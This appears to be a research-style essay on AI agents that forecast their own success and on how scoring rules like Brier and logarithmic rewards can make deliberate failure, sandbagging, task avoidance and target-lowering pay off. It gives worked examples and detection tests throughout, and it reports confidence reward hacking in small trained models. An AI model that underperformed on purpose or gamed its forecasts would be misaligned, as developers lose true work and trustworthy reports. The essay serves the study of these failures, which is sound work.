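# Target-lowering and strategic underperformance when AI agents forecast their own success

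## AI agents that forecast their own success, and how forecasts are scored

An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out a task in many steps by reading files, running commands and using the output to choose its next action. Developers can ask an agent for a self-forecast, the probability that it will succeed, and can train it to forecast better by rewarding it when that probability matches the result. But the agent also produces the result, so it could earn the reward by predicting failure and then failing, or by picking tasks whose outcome is easy to predict. If a developer uses the agent's forecasts and results to set later targets, the agent may also benefit from keeping both low.

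Target-lowering means stating a forecast below one's true expectation, or bringing about a lower target, because this increases one's reward. Strategic underperformance means doing worse than one could because the worse result brings more reward, now or later. People do both. Managers propose targets below what they expect to achieve, which leaves budgetary slack, and workers hold back output so that good results do not raise their later targets, which is known as the ratchet effect. The principal is the party that sets the rewards, such as an employer, a planner or, for an AI agent, the developer who trains it.

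### What the forecast is for

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) begins with the example of a software engineer who has to fix an error in a login service. Before she gives the job to a coding agent, she asks how likely the agent is to succeed.

Whether a user should delegate a task to an AI agent depends on the agent's chance of success, p. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this choice using the value r of a finished task, the effort e the user spends if she does it herself, and the agent's fee c. The model assumes that she always succeeds on her own, so doing the task herself is worth r − e. Delegating is worth rp − c, which is higher when p exceeds 1 − (e − c)/r. For example, if a finished feature is worth 100, her effort is 40 and the agent's fee is 10, the threshold is 0.7.

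An agent can use a similar calculation to decide when to call in a person. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), an agent that has reached a decision can either implement it and risk an error, or escalate it and take up somebody's time. If an error is ten times as bad as taking up that person's time, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 0.9. Agents therefore escalate too rarely if they are overconfident and too often if they are underconfident.

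Forecasts are useful at several points in a task. Kaddour and colleagues asked for them before the agent started, when a low forecast can justify skipping the attempt. They asked again a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, when a falling forecast could justify stopping early. They also asked after the agent finished, when reviewers could concentrate on the submissions with low forecasts and let the rest through.

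All of this depends on forecasts being roughly right, and so far they have mostly been much too high. Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that usually touch several files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of them, but when judging its finished work it estimated a 73% chance of success on average. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 27% and 61%. Gemini 3 Pro was the most overconfident of the three, with a 22% success rate and an average estimate of 77% after finishing and 99% before starting. Most of the large errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts on failed tasks were 0.7 or above, while only 11% of the forecasts on solved tasks were below 0.3.

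The estimates came from a second copy of the model, which could read the code but not change it. That copy could not make its forecast come true, so these figures measure overconfidence rather than strategic behavior.

The pattern has persisted in newer models. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success before attempting short programming tasks, and every model was overconfident. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested much harder problems. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving. An audit removed 13 that were already solved or had faulty wording. The model's forecasts for the remaining 87 averaged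 61.7%, but it resolved nine, or 10.3%.

Resolving nine open conjectures is a substantial result, and the model's forecasts did contain information. When a conjecture it resolved was compared with one it failed on, the resolved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time, against 50% by chance. The forecasts were therefore of some use for deciding what to try first, but of very little use as probabilities. Target-lowering would produce the opposite error, forecasts that are too low, and it is a risk of training a model to be less overconfident.

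### Policy, episode and reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program grades the attempts, and an algorithm uses the grades to adjust the model. The policy is the model's current rule for choosing its next action from what has happened so far. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the instructions to the final result, and the reward is the number the grader gives it. Training tends to make a behaviour more common if episodes containing it score higher, whether or not the agent wants reward or plans for it.

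Developers commonly reward correctness alone, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this encourages confident guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as an admission of ignorance and a lucky guess earns the full reward. They have the model state its confidence alongside each answer, and they add a second reward, for forecasting accurately, to the usual correctness reward.

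In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) applied the idea to agents that act over many steps. The agent, a small Qwen2.5 model, played ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. At every step it printed an action and a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. In each of 120 training rounds, it made six attempts at each of four tasks. The grader scored every forecast against whether that attempt ended in success or failure.

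### Calibration, and what it leaves out

An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match its actual success rates, so that it succeeds at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. Calibration can't be measured from a single task, so researchers sort many forecasts into bands, often ten, and find the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each band. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each band. In the lowest band that Khaitan and colleagues used, from 0.50 to 0.59, the model's forecasts for 42 conjectures averaged 0.525, but it resolved 4.8% of them, a gap of about 0.48.

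An agent can be well calibrated without helping its user decide which tasks to give it. If it succeeds on 20% of its tasks and forecasts a 20% chance of success every time, its calibration error is zero, but its forecasts don't distinguish likely successes from likely failures. Hathidara takes this problem into account. Training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12, but average stated confidence also fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful episodes, and much of the improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds.

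A separate measure, discrimination, provides better evidence. It is the chance that a forecast from a successful attempt is higher than one from a failed attempt. Over the first three steps, discrimination rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the exact reward. Untrained coding agents can score close to chance, which is 0.5. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) reports 0.57 for stated confidence, compared with 0.77 for a method that works from the agent's output.

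Calibration also doesn't measure how well an agent performs. An agent that fails every task and always forecasts a 0% chance of success has a calibration error of zero.

### Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule turns one forecast and one result into a number. Write q for the stated probability of success and y for the result, with y = 1 for success and y = 0 for failure. The two rules that researchers use most in this work are

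- the Brier score, (q − y)²
- the logarithmic score, −ln q after a success and −ln(1 − q) after a failure

Both are penalties, so lower is better, and a developer who uses one as a reward subtracts it. Three forecasts give these penalties:

| Forecast q | Brier, success | Brier, failure | Logarithmic, success | Logarithmic, failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
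| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.303 | 0.105 |

A forecast of 0.5 receives the same score whether the agent succeeds or fails. Under the Brier score, that is 0.25. The forecasts that Khaitan and colleagues collected had an average Brier score of 0.351, which is worse than the model would have got by always forecasting 0.5. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for forecasts near 0 or 1. The Brier score never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit, and a forecast of 0.01 followed by a success gets a logarithmic score of about 4.6.

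Both rules are proper. A proper scoring rule is one under which, if the chance of success is fixed, stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows it. If the true chance is p, the expected penalty for stating q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on the forecast, and it vanishes when q = p. If an agent's chance of success is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, stating 0.9 or 0.5 gives 0.25, and stating 0.1 gives 0.57. The expected logarithmic score is also lowest at q = p, but it penalizes confident errors more heavily.

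### The assumption behind "proper"

The algebra treats p as a fact about the world that the forecaster can report but not change. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace an explicit statement of this condition to a 1956 paper by the computer scientist John McCarthy, who assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event.

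McCarthy (1981) returned to the subject in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik. He compared the problem of paying a weatherman so that he gives his actual probabilities with that of paying a contractor when the outcome of a business depends on the contractor's own efforts. A suitable payoff rule solves the first problem, but McCarthy conjectured that the contractor would try as hard as an owner only if he were sold the business.

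An agent that forecasts its own success can also influence the outcome, but a scoring rule rewards only the accuracy of its forecast. This creates a problem with the second term of the formula, p(1 − p). A weather forecaster can't change this term, because it comes from the uncertainty of the weather, but an agent can. Suppose an agent has a 0.4 chance of finishing a task with full effort. If it tries its best and forecasts 0.4, its average penalty is 0.24. If it deliberately fails and forecasts 0, its penalty is 0. The forecast of 0 is honest, because the agent does fail. The rule still encourages the agent to report p truthfully, but it does nothing to stop the agent from lowering p. If only accuracy were rewarded, failing on purpose would score better than trying at every task the agent is not certain to complete. If success is also rewarded, whether failing on purpose is still the better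 strategy depends on the sizes of the two rewards.

The assumption can also fail when a forecast changes the outcome because other people react to it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of public predictions about the stock market. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through their predictions. A coding agent can influence the outcome more directly, because it writes the code.

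The assumption does hold in some training set-ups. Hathidara also trained agents on recordings of finished episodes, where no forecast could change the result. In the live runs, where the agent did produce the result, the reward counted both success and forecast accuracy. The success rate in those runs stayed between 0.19 and 0.20, compared with 0.20 before training.

### Six behaviours on one hard task

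An agent may forecast a low chance of success and then fail for several reasons, only some of which are strategic. For example, a coding agent might be asked to fix a bug of unknown cause that sometimes makes a payment service charge customers twice. With full effort, the agent would fix the bug in 40 of 100 independent attempts. The figures below are invented to show how six behaviours would look in the records.

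| Behaviour | Stated forecast | Successes in 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest low forecast | 0.40 | about 40 |
| Understated forecast, then full effort | 0.15 | about 40 |
| Deliberate failure | 0.01 | about 1 |
| Avoiding the task | none for this task | no attempts |
| Holding back to keep later targets low | 0.25 | about 25 |
| Low forecast that causes failure, no motive | 0.15 | about 15 |

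The forecasts in four of the six rows are perfectly calibrated. A developer who checks only calibration would catch the understated forecast, which does the least damage to the work, but miss deliberate failure.

A low forecast is usually honest. On any one attempt, an observer sees a low forecast and, more often than not, an unfixed bug. Over many attempts, the forecast matches the success rate. To check that the forecast is honest and the effort is real, the developer can compare the agent with a second copy trained only for correctness. If that copy also fixes the bug in about 40 of 100 attempts, the forecast reward has not lowered the agent's success rate.

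When an agent understates its forecast, it succeeds more often than it predicted. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap as calibration bias, which is accuracy minus average confidence. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time but forecasts 0.15 has a calibration bias of +0.25. A proper scoring rule penalizes this understatement. Under the Brier score, forecasting 0.15 instead of 0.40 adds 0.0625 to the agent's expected penalty. The agent can therefore gain from understating only if the forecast is also used for something other than scoring. For example, the developer might use it to set a target that the agent then beats, as in budgetary slack.

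A low forecast might also keep the agent from being observed at all. Arghal and colleagues note that a user learns whether the agent would have succeeded only if she delegates the task, so an agent that expects to fail can forecast low, be turned down, and leave no failure on record. The language model they tested mostly did the reverse, claiming high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. In the table, plain underconfidence looks the same as strategic understatement. To tell them apart, the developer can ask for the forecast once when it will set a target and once when it will have no consequences. A merely underconfident agent should give about the same number both times.

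In deliberate failure, the agent predicts failure and then fails so that the forecast comes true. It states 0.01 and submits a patch that does not work. Each failed attempt then gets a Brier penalty of 0.0001, far below the honest agent's average of 0.24. The evidence of this behavior is a success rate well below that of the copy trained for correctness alone. Tan and colleagues, who call this confidence reward hacking, found such a drop in small models under some reward formulas. On one of their question sets, the drop was proportionally largest for the hard questions, and a model might answer "Unknown" and state a confidence of 0.

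A single transcript of an agent giving up is little evidence of deliberate underperformance, because weak agents also give up. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that hide their abilities in tests, describes it as a significant challenge to tell deliberate underperformance from an ordinary failure to bring out a model's ability. On a multiple-choice test, anyone who scores clearly below chance must have recognised the right answers and avoided them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. The below-chance check also can't be used on bug fixes, which have no chance score to compare against.

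If the agent avoids a task by handing the payment bug back or picking another ticket from the queue, its forecasts on the tasks it does attempt may still be excellent, so the observer also has to count the tasks missing from the records. Declining is often the right thing to do. Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and an agent with a 0.4 chance of success should decline those terms. Declining becomes a problem when the agent turns down work that is worth attempting because the outcome is hard to predict. To check for this, the developer can assign tasks at random and compare success rates with those on tasks the agent chose. The developer can also vary the reward for accurate forecasts to see whether the agent's choice of tasks changes.

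An agent that holds back succeeds less often than it could in order to get a lower target later. Suppose the developer counts successes every month and sets the next month's target from them. The agent could fix the bug in 40 of 100 attempts but does so in 25, and it honestly forecasts a success rate of 0.25. The forecast matches the results, so nothing looks odd within the month. The agent benefits later, through the lower target, and would benefit even if nobody had asked for a forecast. Deliberate failure, by contrast, is rewarded in the same episode. To test for holding back, the developer can fix later targets in advance, so that current results don't affect them, and see whether the success rate rises towards 40%.

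A long record of scores may also help distinguish strategic underperformance from incompetence. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) presents a statistical test intended to do this from a series of scores. Barkan and colleagues observe that an agent must know which items it could solve to hit a chosen low score, so an overconfident model will score below its target: it deliberately fails some items it could solve, then also fails others it expected to get right.

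In the last behaviour, the agent gains nothing from a low forecast. It states a 0.15 chance of success, perhaps only because the bug report is long and confusing, and the forecast can then lead to failure in two ways. The forecast becomes part of the text from which the agent generates its next steps, so the agent may abandon the search sooner. Or a monitoring program may halt every run whose forecast drops below 0.2. Developers could easily create this second problem by accident. In the runs that Kaddour and colleagues studied, Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and forecasts fell at least as far on tasks that ended in success. A program that stopped runs because of low forecasts would have turned successful runs into failures and then recorded the forecasts as accurate.

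Oesterheld and colleagues call a prediction a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs once the forecaster has made it. Here 0.15 and 0.40 can both be fixed points for the same agent and the same bug. An observer can test whether the low forecast affects performance by replacing the 0.15 in the transcript with 0.40 and letting the run continue. If the success rate recovers, the low forecast was reducing it. That alone does not rule out deliberate failure, since an agent trained to make its forecasts come true might also respond to the edited number. The observer can then repeat the test on a copy that has never been rewarded for accurate forecasts. If low forecasts also reduce the copy's success rate, rewards for accuracy are not causing the effect. Training may blur this distinction, though. An agent that happens to give up after low forecasts gets good forecast scores for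 those episodes, so a developer who rewards accuracy may then reinforce giving up, even if the agent had no motive for it at first.

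## When predicting failure and then failing earns more reward

When a developer rewards only accurate forecasts, an honest agent with probability p of success expects a Brier penalty of p(1 − p), which it can avoid by predicting failure and then failing on purpose. Rewarding success as well can remove this incentive, depending on the size of the reward and the scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, no finite reward is enough.

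### Adding a reward for success

Let L be the correctness reward. With forecast q and result y, the agent receives

L·y − (q − y)².

An agent that tries its best and forecasts honestly earns Lp on average for its successes and loses p(1 − p) to the Brier penalty. Its expected reward is

Lp − p(1 − p) = p(p − (1 − L)).

Forecasting 0 and failing earns exactly 0. Deliberate failure therefore pays whenever p is below 1 − L.

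Deliberate failure is worth 0 in every example here and in the table. If L = 0.5, honest effort on a task with p = 0.3 is worth 0.3 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.06, so the agent does better by failing. With p = 0.7, honest effort is worth 0.7 × 0.2 = +0.14, so the agent should try. If the developer raises L to 1, honest effort is worth p², which is never negative, so deliberate failure never earns more. The table gives the value of honest effort for more cases.

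| Chance of success p | L = 0 | L = 0.5 | L = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

The agent with a 0.4 chance of fixing the payment bug would give up at L = 0.5, where trying is worth −0.04. At L = 0.7, trying is worth +0.04, so the agent would try to fix this bug but still give up on any bug it had less than a 0.3 chance of fixing.

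### How large the reward has to be

Damani and colleagues proved a condition that covers every proper scoring rule. Write S(q, 1) for the penalty after a success and S(q, 0) for the penalty after a failure. The best expected reward available to an agent with success chance p is

W(p) = Lp − [p·S(p, 1) + (1 − p)·S(p, 0)].

If W never falls as p rises, an agent can't gain by making itself worse. To find out when that holds, raise p slightly. This changes W in two ways: success becomes more likely, and the honest forecast moves up with p. The second change has no first-order effect, because under a proper rule q = p already gives the smallest expected penalty, and near a minimum a small step makes almost no difference. Only the first change counts, so the slope of W is

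W′(p) = L − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

W never falls if and only if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is at most L for every p. (The appendix of the paper has sign errors in its formula for W and in the last line of its derivative, but it states the condition correctly.)

Damani and colleagues' condition amounts to requiring that success score at least as well as failure after any forecast. Once the agent has stated q, S(q, 1) − S(q, 0) is the extra penalty for succeeding instead of failing. Suppose L = 0.5 and an agent says 0.2 before it starts work. It then gets 0.5 − 0.64 = −0.14 if it succeeds and −0.04 if it fails, so after that forecast it earns more by failing. With L = 1, success would earn 0.36, and the agent would earn more by succeeding.

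For the Brier score the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p. This is largest at p = 0, where it equals 1, so L = 1 is enough and anything smaller leaves some hard tasks on which failing pays. The spherical score, another proper rule that Damani and colleagues list, gives the same minimum of 1. For the logarithmic score the difference is

−ln p + ln(1 − p) = ln((1 − p)/p),

which is 2.2 at p = 0.1, 4.6 at p = 0.01 and 6.9 at p = 0.001, and has no upper limit. However large L is, on some sufficiently hard tasks an agent does better by failing. The trouble comes from the feature that makes the logarithmic score attractive, its heavy penalty for confident errors. An agent that says 0.001 and then unexpectedly succeeds has made a confident error.

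At L = 1 the Brier reward only just passes, because a correct answer with a forecast of 0 earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with that forecast. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, treats this tie as a "safe failure" loophole and closes it with a margin, so that every correct answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. A Brier reward with L = 2 has this margin. The margin makes no difference to the theorem, but it matters a good deal once effort counts against the agent.

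### Tan and colleagues' conditions and thresholds

Tan and colleagues start from a more general reward. The developer chooses any two smooth functions, f(q) for a correct answer with forecast q and g(q) for a wrong one, so the bonus for success can itself vary with the forecast. They call the pair non-hackable if

- f rises with q and g falls
- an honest forecast gives the highest expected reward
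- the highest expected reward rises with the agent's chance of success.

A weaker version allows ties. Rewarding correctness alone, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, satisfies only the weaker version, because the forecast has no effect on the reward. Tan and colleagues also prove that the first property follows from the second, so only the third adds to the usual theory of scoring rules. A developer can check the third property by looking only at forecasts close to 0. Since f rises and g falls, if f is at least as large as g there, it is at least as large everywhere.

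They label their rewards by the weight k on the forecast penalty, keeping the reward for success at 1. Brier-2 therefore pays 1 − 2(1 − q)² for a correct answer and −2q² for a wrong one. This is the L = 0.5 reward from above with everything doubled, and the agent's best strategy is the same. Log-1 pays 1 + ln q and ln(1 − q). Both rewards have two thresholds, which are easy to confuse:

| Reward | Best expected reward starts to rise at | Honest effort beats total failure above |
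| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier-1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier-2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Log-1 | about 0.269 | about 0.648 |

The right-hand column shows which tasks a reward-maximising agent would give up on. Under Log-1, it would give up on any task with less than about a 65% chance of success, which for many agents is most of their work. The middle column describes small changes in effort. Under Brier-2, an agent with a 0.4 chance of success would earn more reward by failing completely, but slacking slightly would reduce its reward. Below 0.25, even slacking slightly would increase its reward. Reinforcement learning changes a policy in small steps, so an agent may learn to fail deliberately more easily on tasks below the lower threshold than on tasks between the two thresholds.

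A developer may want an agent to give up on long shots, for example because a wrong answer would mislead someone. Tan and colleagues describe how to build a reward with a chosen threshold, but their method sets the threshold in the middle column. Under the Brier score, total failure earns more reward than trying until the chance of success reaches twice that threshold. To make an agent give up when its chance of success is below 0.2, the developer should set L to 0.8, which puts the lower threshold at 0.1.

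### Limiting how low a forecast can go

A developer can rescue the logarithmic score by clipping, which means treating any forecast below some small number ε as ε and any forecast above 1 − ε as 1 − ε. The condition then has to hold only from ε upwards, and the correctness reward has to be at least ln((1 − ε)/ε):

| Lowest forecast ε | Correctness reward needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.20 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 |
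| 0.01 | 4.60 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 |

In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the lowest forecast a model could give was 1/202. They included a logarithmic reward with k = 1/ln 202 (about 0.19), equivalent to a correctness reward of about 5.3. This reward is non-hackable for forecasts above 1/203, so the lowest available forecast is just within that range. They trace the idea to a "truncated logarithmic scoring system" in a 1966 paper on testing by Shuford, Albert and Massengill.

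Clipping makes low forecasts less informative. If ε = 0.01, an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success does best to forecast 0.01, so a user can't tell that task from one with a one-in-a-hundred chance. Clipping also can't replace a large enough correctness reward. With L = 1, the developer would have to forbid every forecast below 0.269, and the agent could no longer warn users that a task was nearly hopeless.

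*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses a clipped logarithmic reward with no reward for correctness. By the reasoning above, this should make a model fail on everything. The paper avoids the problem by having the model write its answer first and then treating that answer as part of the question. Training adjusts only the words in which the model states its confidence. The forecasting reward isn't used to train the answer, so p is fixed, as the theory of proper scoring rules requires. This works well for a forecast made after the work, but an earlier forecast could still influence the result.

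### Rewards built from decisions to answer or abstain

The L = 1 Brier reward is less arbitrary than it may look, because it also follows from asking how sure a model should be before it answers at all.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that a test state a confidence target t in its instructions. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). Answering is then worth

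p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. A target of 0.5 makes a wrong answer cost 1, and a target of 0.9 makes it cost 9. For 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2. A model that answers when its chance of being right exceeds the target, and otherwise says that it doesn't know, does as well as possible at every target. The paper calls this behavioral calibration. A model that does not expect to succeed has no need to fail on purpose here, because it can openly decline for the same reward.

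Two groups turned this into a reward for stated probabilities by imagining that the agent's answer and forecast go to a crowd of users, each with her own target. A user accepts the answer if the forecast reaches her target and otherwise treats it as "I don't know". The agent's reward is the average over the crowd. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, spread the targets evenly between 0 and 1. With a forecast of q, a correct answer then earns q and a wrong one earns q + ln(1 − q). If the forecast is 0.7, a correct answer earns 0.7 and a wrong one loses about 0.50.

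*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first rescales the rewards so that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. The decision rule stays the same, but users' high targets no longer lead to enormous penalties. The average reward over evenly spread targets is 2qy − q², which equals y − (q − y)², the Brier reward with L = 1.

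These rewards never favour failure. A user in the crowd who accepts the answer gives a higher reward if it is right, and a user who rejects it gives the same reward either way, so for any forecast the average reward can't be higher for a wrong answer than for a right one. Tan and colleagues also prove the converse, that every weakly non-hackable reward is a weighted average of this kind plus one constant for right answers or another for wrong answers, with the first at least as large as the second.

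Wu, Liu and colleagues also tried a crowd concentrated near 0 and 1, leaving out targets within ε of either. The average is then a clipped logarithmic score with a built-in bonus for success. Before they rescale the score, that bonus equals the minimum in the table above, ln((1 − ε)/ε).

The mix of targets affects how the reward treats errors in the forecast. Suppose an agent's true chance of success is 0.5. Under the Brier reward, stating either 0.7 or 0.3 lowers its reward by 0.04 on average. Under Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues' reward, stating 0.7 lowers it by about 0.055 and stating 0.3 by about 0.032, so an agent unsure of its own ability does better to err on the low side. Neither reward favors deliberate failure, but the second penalizes an understated forecast less, which could matter if someone later uses the forecast to set a target.

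### Failing only some of the time

An agent doesn't have to choose between full effort and certain failure. Tan and colleagues describe one that answers properly on a fraction of its attempts, writes gibberish on the rest, and states the success rate that results. Take an agent that could succeed 40% of the time, with L = 0.5:

| Share of attempts on which it tries | Success rate and forecast | Expected reward |
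| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.4 | −0.04 |
| Half | 0.2 | −0.06 |
| One in eight | 0.05 | −0.0225 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The forecasts are perfectly calibrated in every row. Trying only one time in eight earns more reward than full effort, which shows that the reward is hackable. Failing every time earns even more, and not just because of the numbers chosen.

This is because W is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. W is convex because expected reward for any given forecast is a straight line in p, and W takes the highest of these lines at each value of p. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that proper scoring rules correspond to convex functions of the forecaster's belief, as *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recounts.

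Suppose the agent tries on a share s of its attempts and states sp each time. Its expected reward is W(sp). It could instead decide before each attempt whether to try, then state p when it tries and 0 when it doesn't. This earns sW(p) + (1 − s)W(0), which is at least W(sp) because W is convex. The second strategy does better because its forecasts carry more information. Its reward is a weighted average of W(p) and W(0), so it can't exceed the larger of the two. Either always trying or never trying therefore earns at least as much as any mixture.

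This result holds for tasks with the same chance of success, but across a varied set of tasks the best strategy can still look like partial slacking. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have p = 0.3 and half have p = 0.7, again with L = 0.5. An honest agent succeeds on 50% of them. A reward-maximising agent deliberately fails all the hard tasks and tries on all the easy ones, so it succeeds on 35%. Its forecasts are still perfectly calibrated, its average Brier penalty falls from 0.21 to 0.105, and its discrimination rises from 0.70 to 0.88. A developer looking only at the forecast scores would conclude that the agent had improved.

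Tan and colleagues point out that an agent's success rate may not fall during training even if it learns to predict failure and then fail. If the agent gets better at easy questions while it abandons hard ones, overall accuracy can still rise. Tracking success rates separately for easy and hard tasks is a better check.

### When trying has a cost

So far, trying has not reduced the agent's reward. In practice, a developer may subtract some reward for long answers or for each command an agent runs. None of these papers works out how such a penalty affects deliberate failure, but a short calculation extends their formulas to include it. Let e be the penalty for a full attempt, and suppose that giving up carries no penalty.

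If the developer rewards only correctness, with L = 1, trying is worth p − e, so the agent gives up when p is below e. Adding the Brier term makes trying worth p² − e, so the agent gives up when p is below the square root of e. With e = 0.04, this raises the chance of success below which the agent gives up from 4% to 20%.

| Cost of trying e | Correctness reward only, L = 1 | With Brier term, L = 1 | With Brier term, L = 2 |
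| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

*Chance of success below which the agent gives up.*

If a success is worth 1 to the developer and an attempt costs 0.04, the agent should attempt every task with a success probability above 0.04. Any task it drops between 0.04 and 0.2 is lost work. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is that failing never beats trying when trying is free. The L = 1 reward leaves little to gain from hard tasks. At p = 0.1, trying is worth 0.01 instead of 0.1, so even a small cost outweighs it. Raising L to 2 brings the thresholds back roughly to where they were. This is a practical argument for the margin in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, and I think it is stronger than the argument from the tie at a forecast of 0.

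The Brier term also changes how much care an agent takes. Suppose a quick guess succeeds with chance a and careful work raises that to b. Under a correctness reward alone, careful work adds b − a to the expected reward. With the Brier term and L = 1, it adds b² − a², which is (b − a)(b + a). Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 then adds 0.03 instead of 0.10, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. If the agent works carefully only when doing so adds more than 0.05, it stops taking care on the hard task but continues on the easy one. An agent that can pick its own tasks has a similar reason to prefer easy ones.

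### What the theorems assume

Both theorems cover a single answer that is either right or wrong. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work, but it matters for coding agents because their patches may pass some tests and fail others. Suppose the result y can be any fraction from 0 to 1, the agent forecasts its expected score q, and the reward is still y − (q − y)². An agent has a 0.2 chance of finding a complete fix and otherwise scores 0. If it always submits its best work and forecasts 0.2, it earns 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04 on average. If it instead spoils each complete fix so that it passes only 62.5% of the tests, and forecasts 0.125, it earns 0.0625 on average. So L = 1 no longer rules out strategic underperformance when partial credit is possible. With a reward of this form, a better result always earns a higher reward only if L is at least 2.

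The theorems also compare trying with failing on one given task, so they don't cover an agent that can choose which task to attempt.

Finally, these results apply to an agent that maximises its average reward. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* notes that the quadratic rule, which includes the Brier score, is not proper for a risk-averse agent. Under the L = 1 Brier reward, such an agent would understate its chance of success, because success earns 2q more than failure and a lower forecast narrows that gap. It would still have no reason to fail, since success scores at least as well as failure after any forecast.

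Group relative policy optimization, a common training method, can also depart from average reward. It samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, show that when a group contains only two different rewards, the division cancels the size of the gap between them. If half the answers abstain and half are wrong, the training signal is +1 for abstaining and −1 for being wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. They argue that this is why the target in the instructions had no effect on Wu, Liu and colleagues' models. When they removed the division, models did respond to the target. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues also left out the division. A developer who keeps it can't assume that their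 choice of L will have its intended effect.

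## What language models did when trained on such rewards

Small language models can learn to predict failure and then fail when this earns more reward, though they do not always do so. Tan and colleagues trained models with rewards above and below the safe threshold. When they rewarded only accurate forecasts, the models almost stopped giving correct answers. When they also rewarded success, but too little, answer accuracy collapsed on one set of questions, fell on another and barely changed on the other two.

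### How the models were trained

The experiments used Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 4 billion, and Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model. There were four sets of questions:

- BigMath, maths problems graded by how often another model, Llama 3.1 8B, solves them
- DeepMath-103K, difficult maths problems graded by GPT-4o's estimates of their difficulty
- HotpotQA, questions that require facts from two of ten supplied texts
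- HotpotQA-Modified, the same kind of question with two of the ten texts removed

In HotpotQA-Modified, easy questions keep both relevant texts and medium questions keep one. Hard questions keep neither, so the model has to rely on what it learned in earlier training. Only Qwen 2.5 was trained on all four sets, and the results below are for that model unless another is named.

At each training step, the model answered 64 questions eight times each. Each time, it wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence from 0 to 100. A program graded the answers, and training reinforced those that scored above the average for the same question. After 500 steps, Tan and colleagues had the model answer each test question 16 times.

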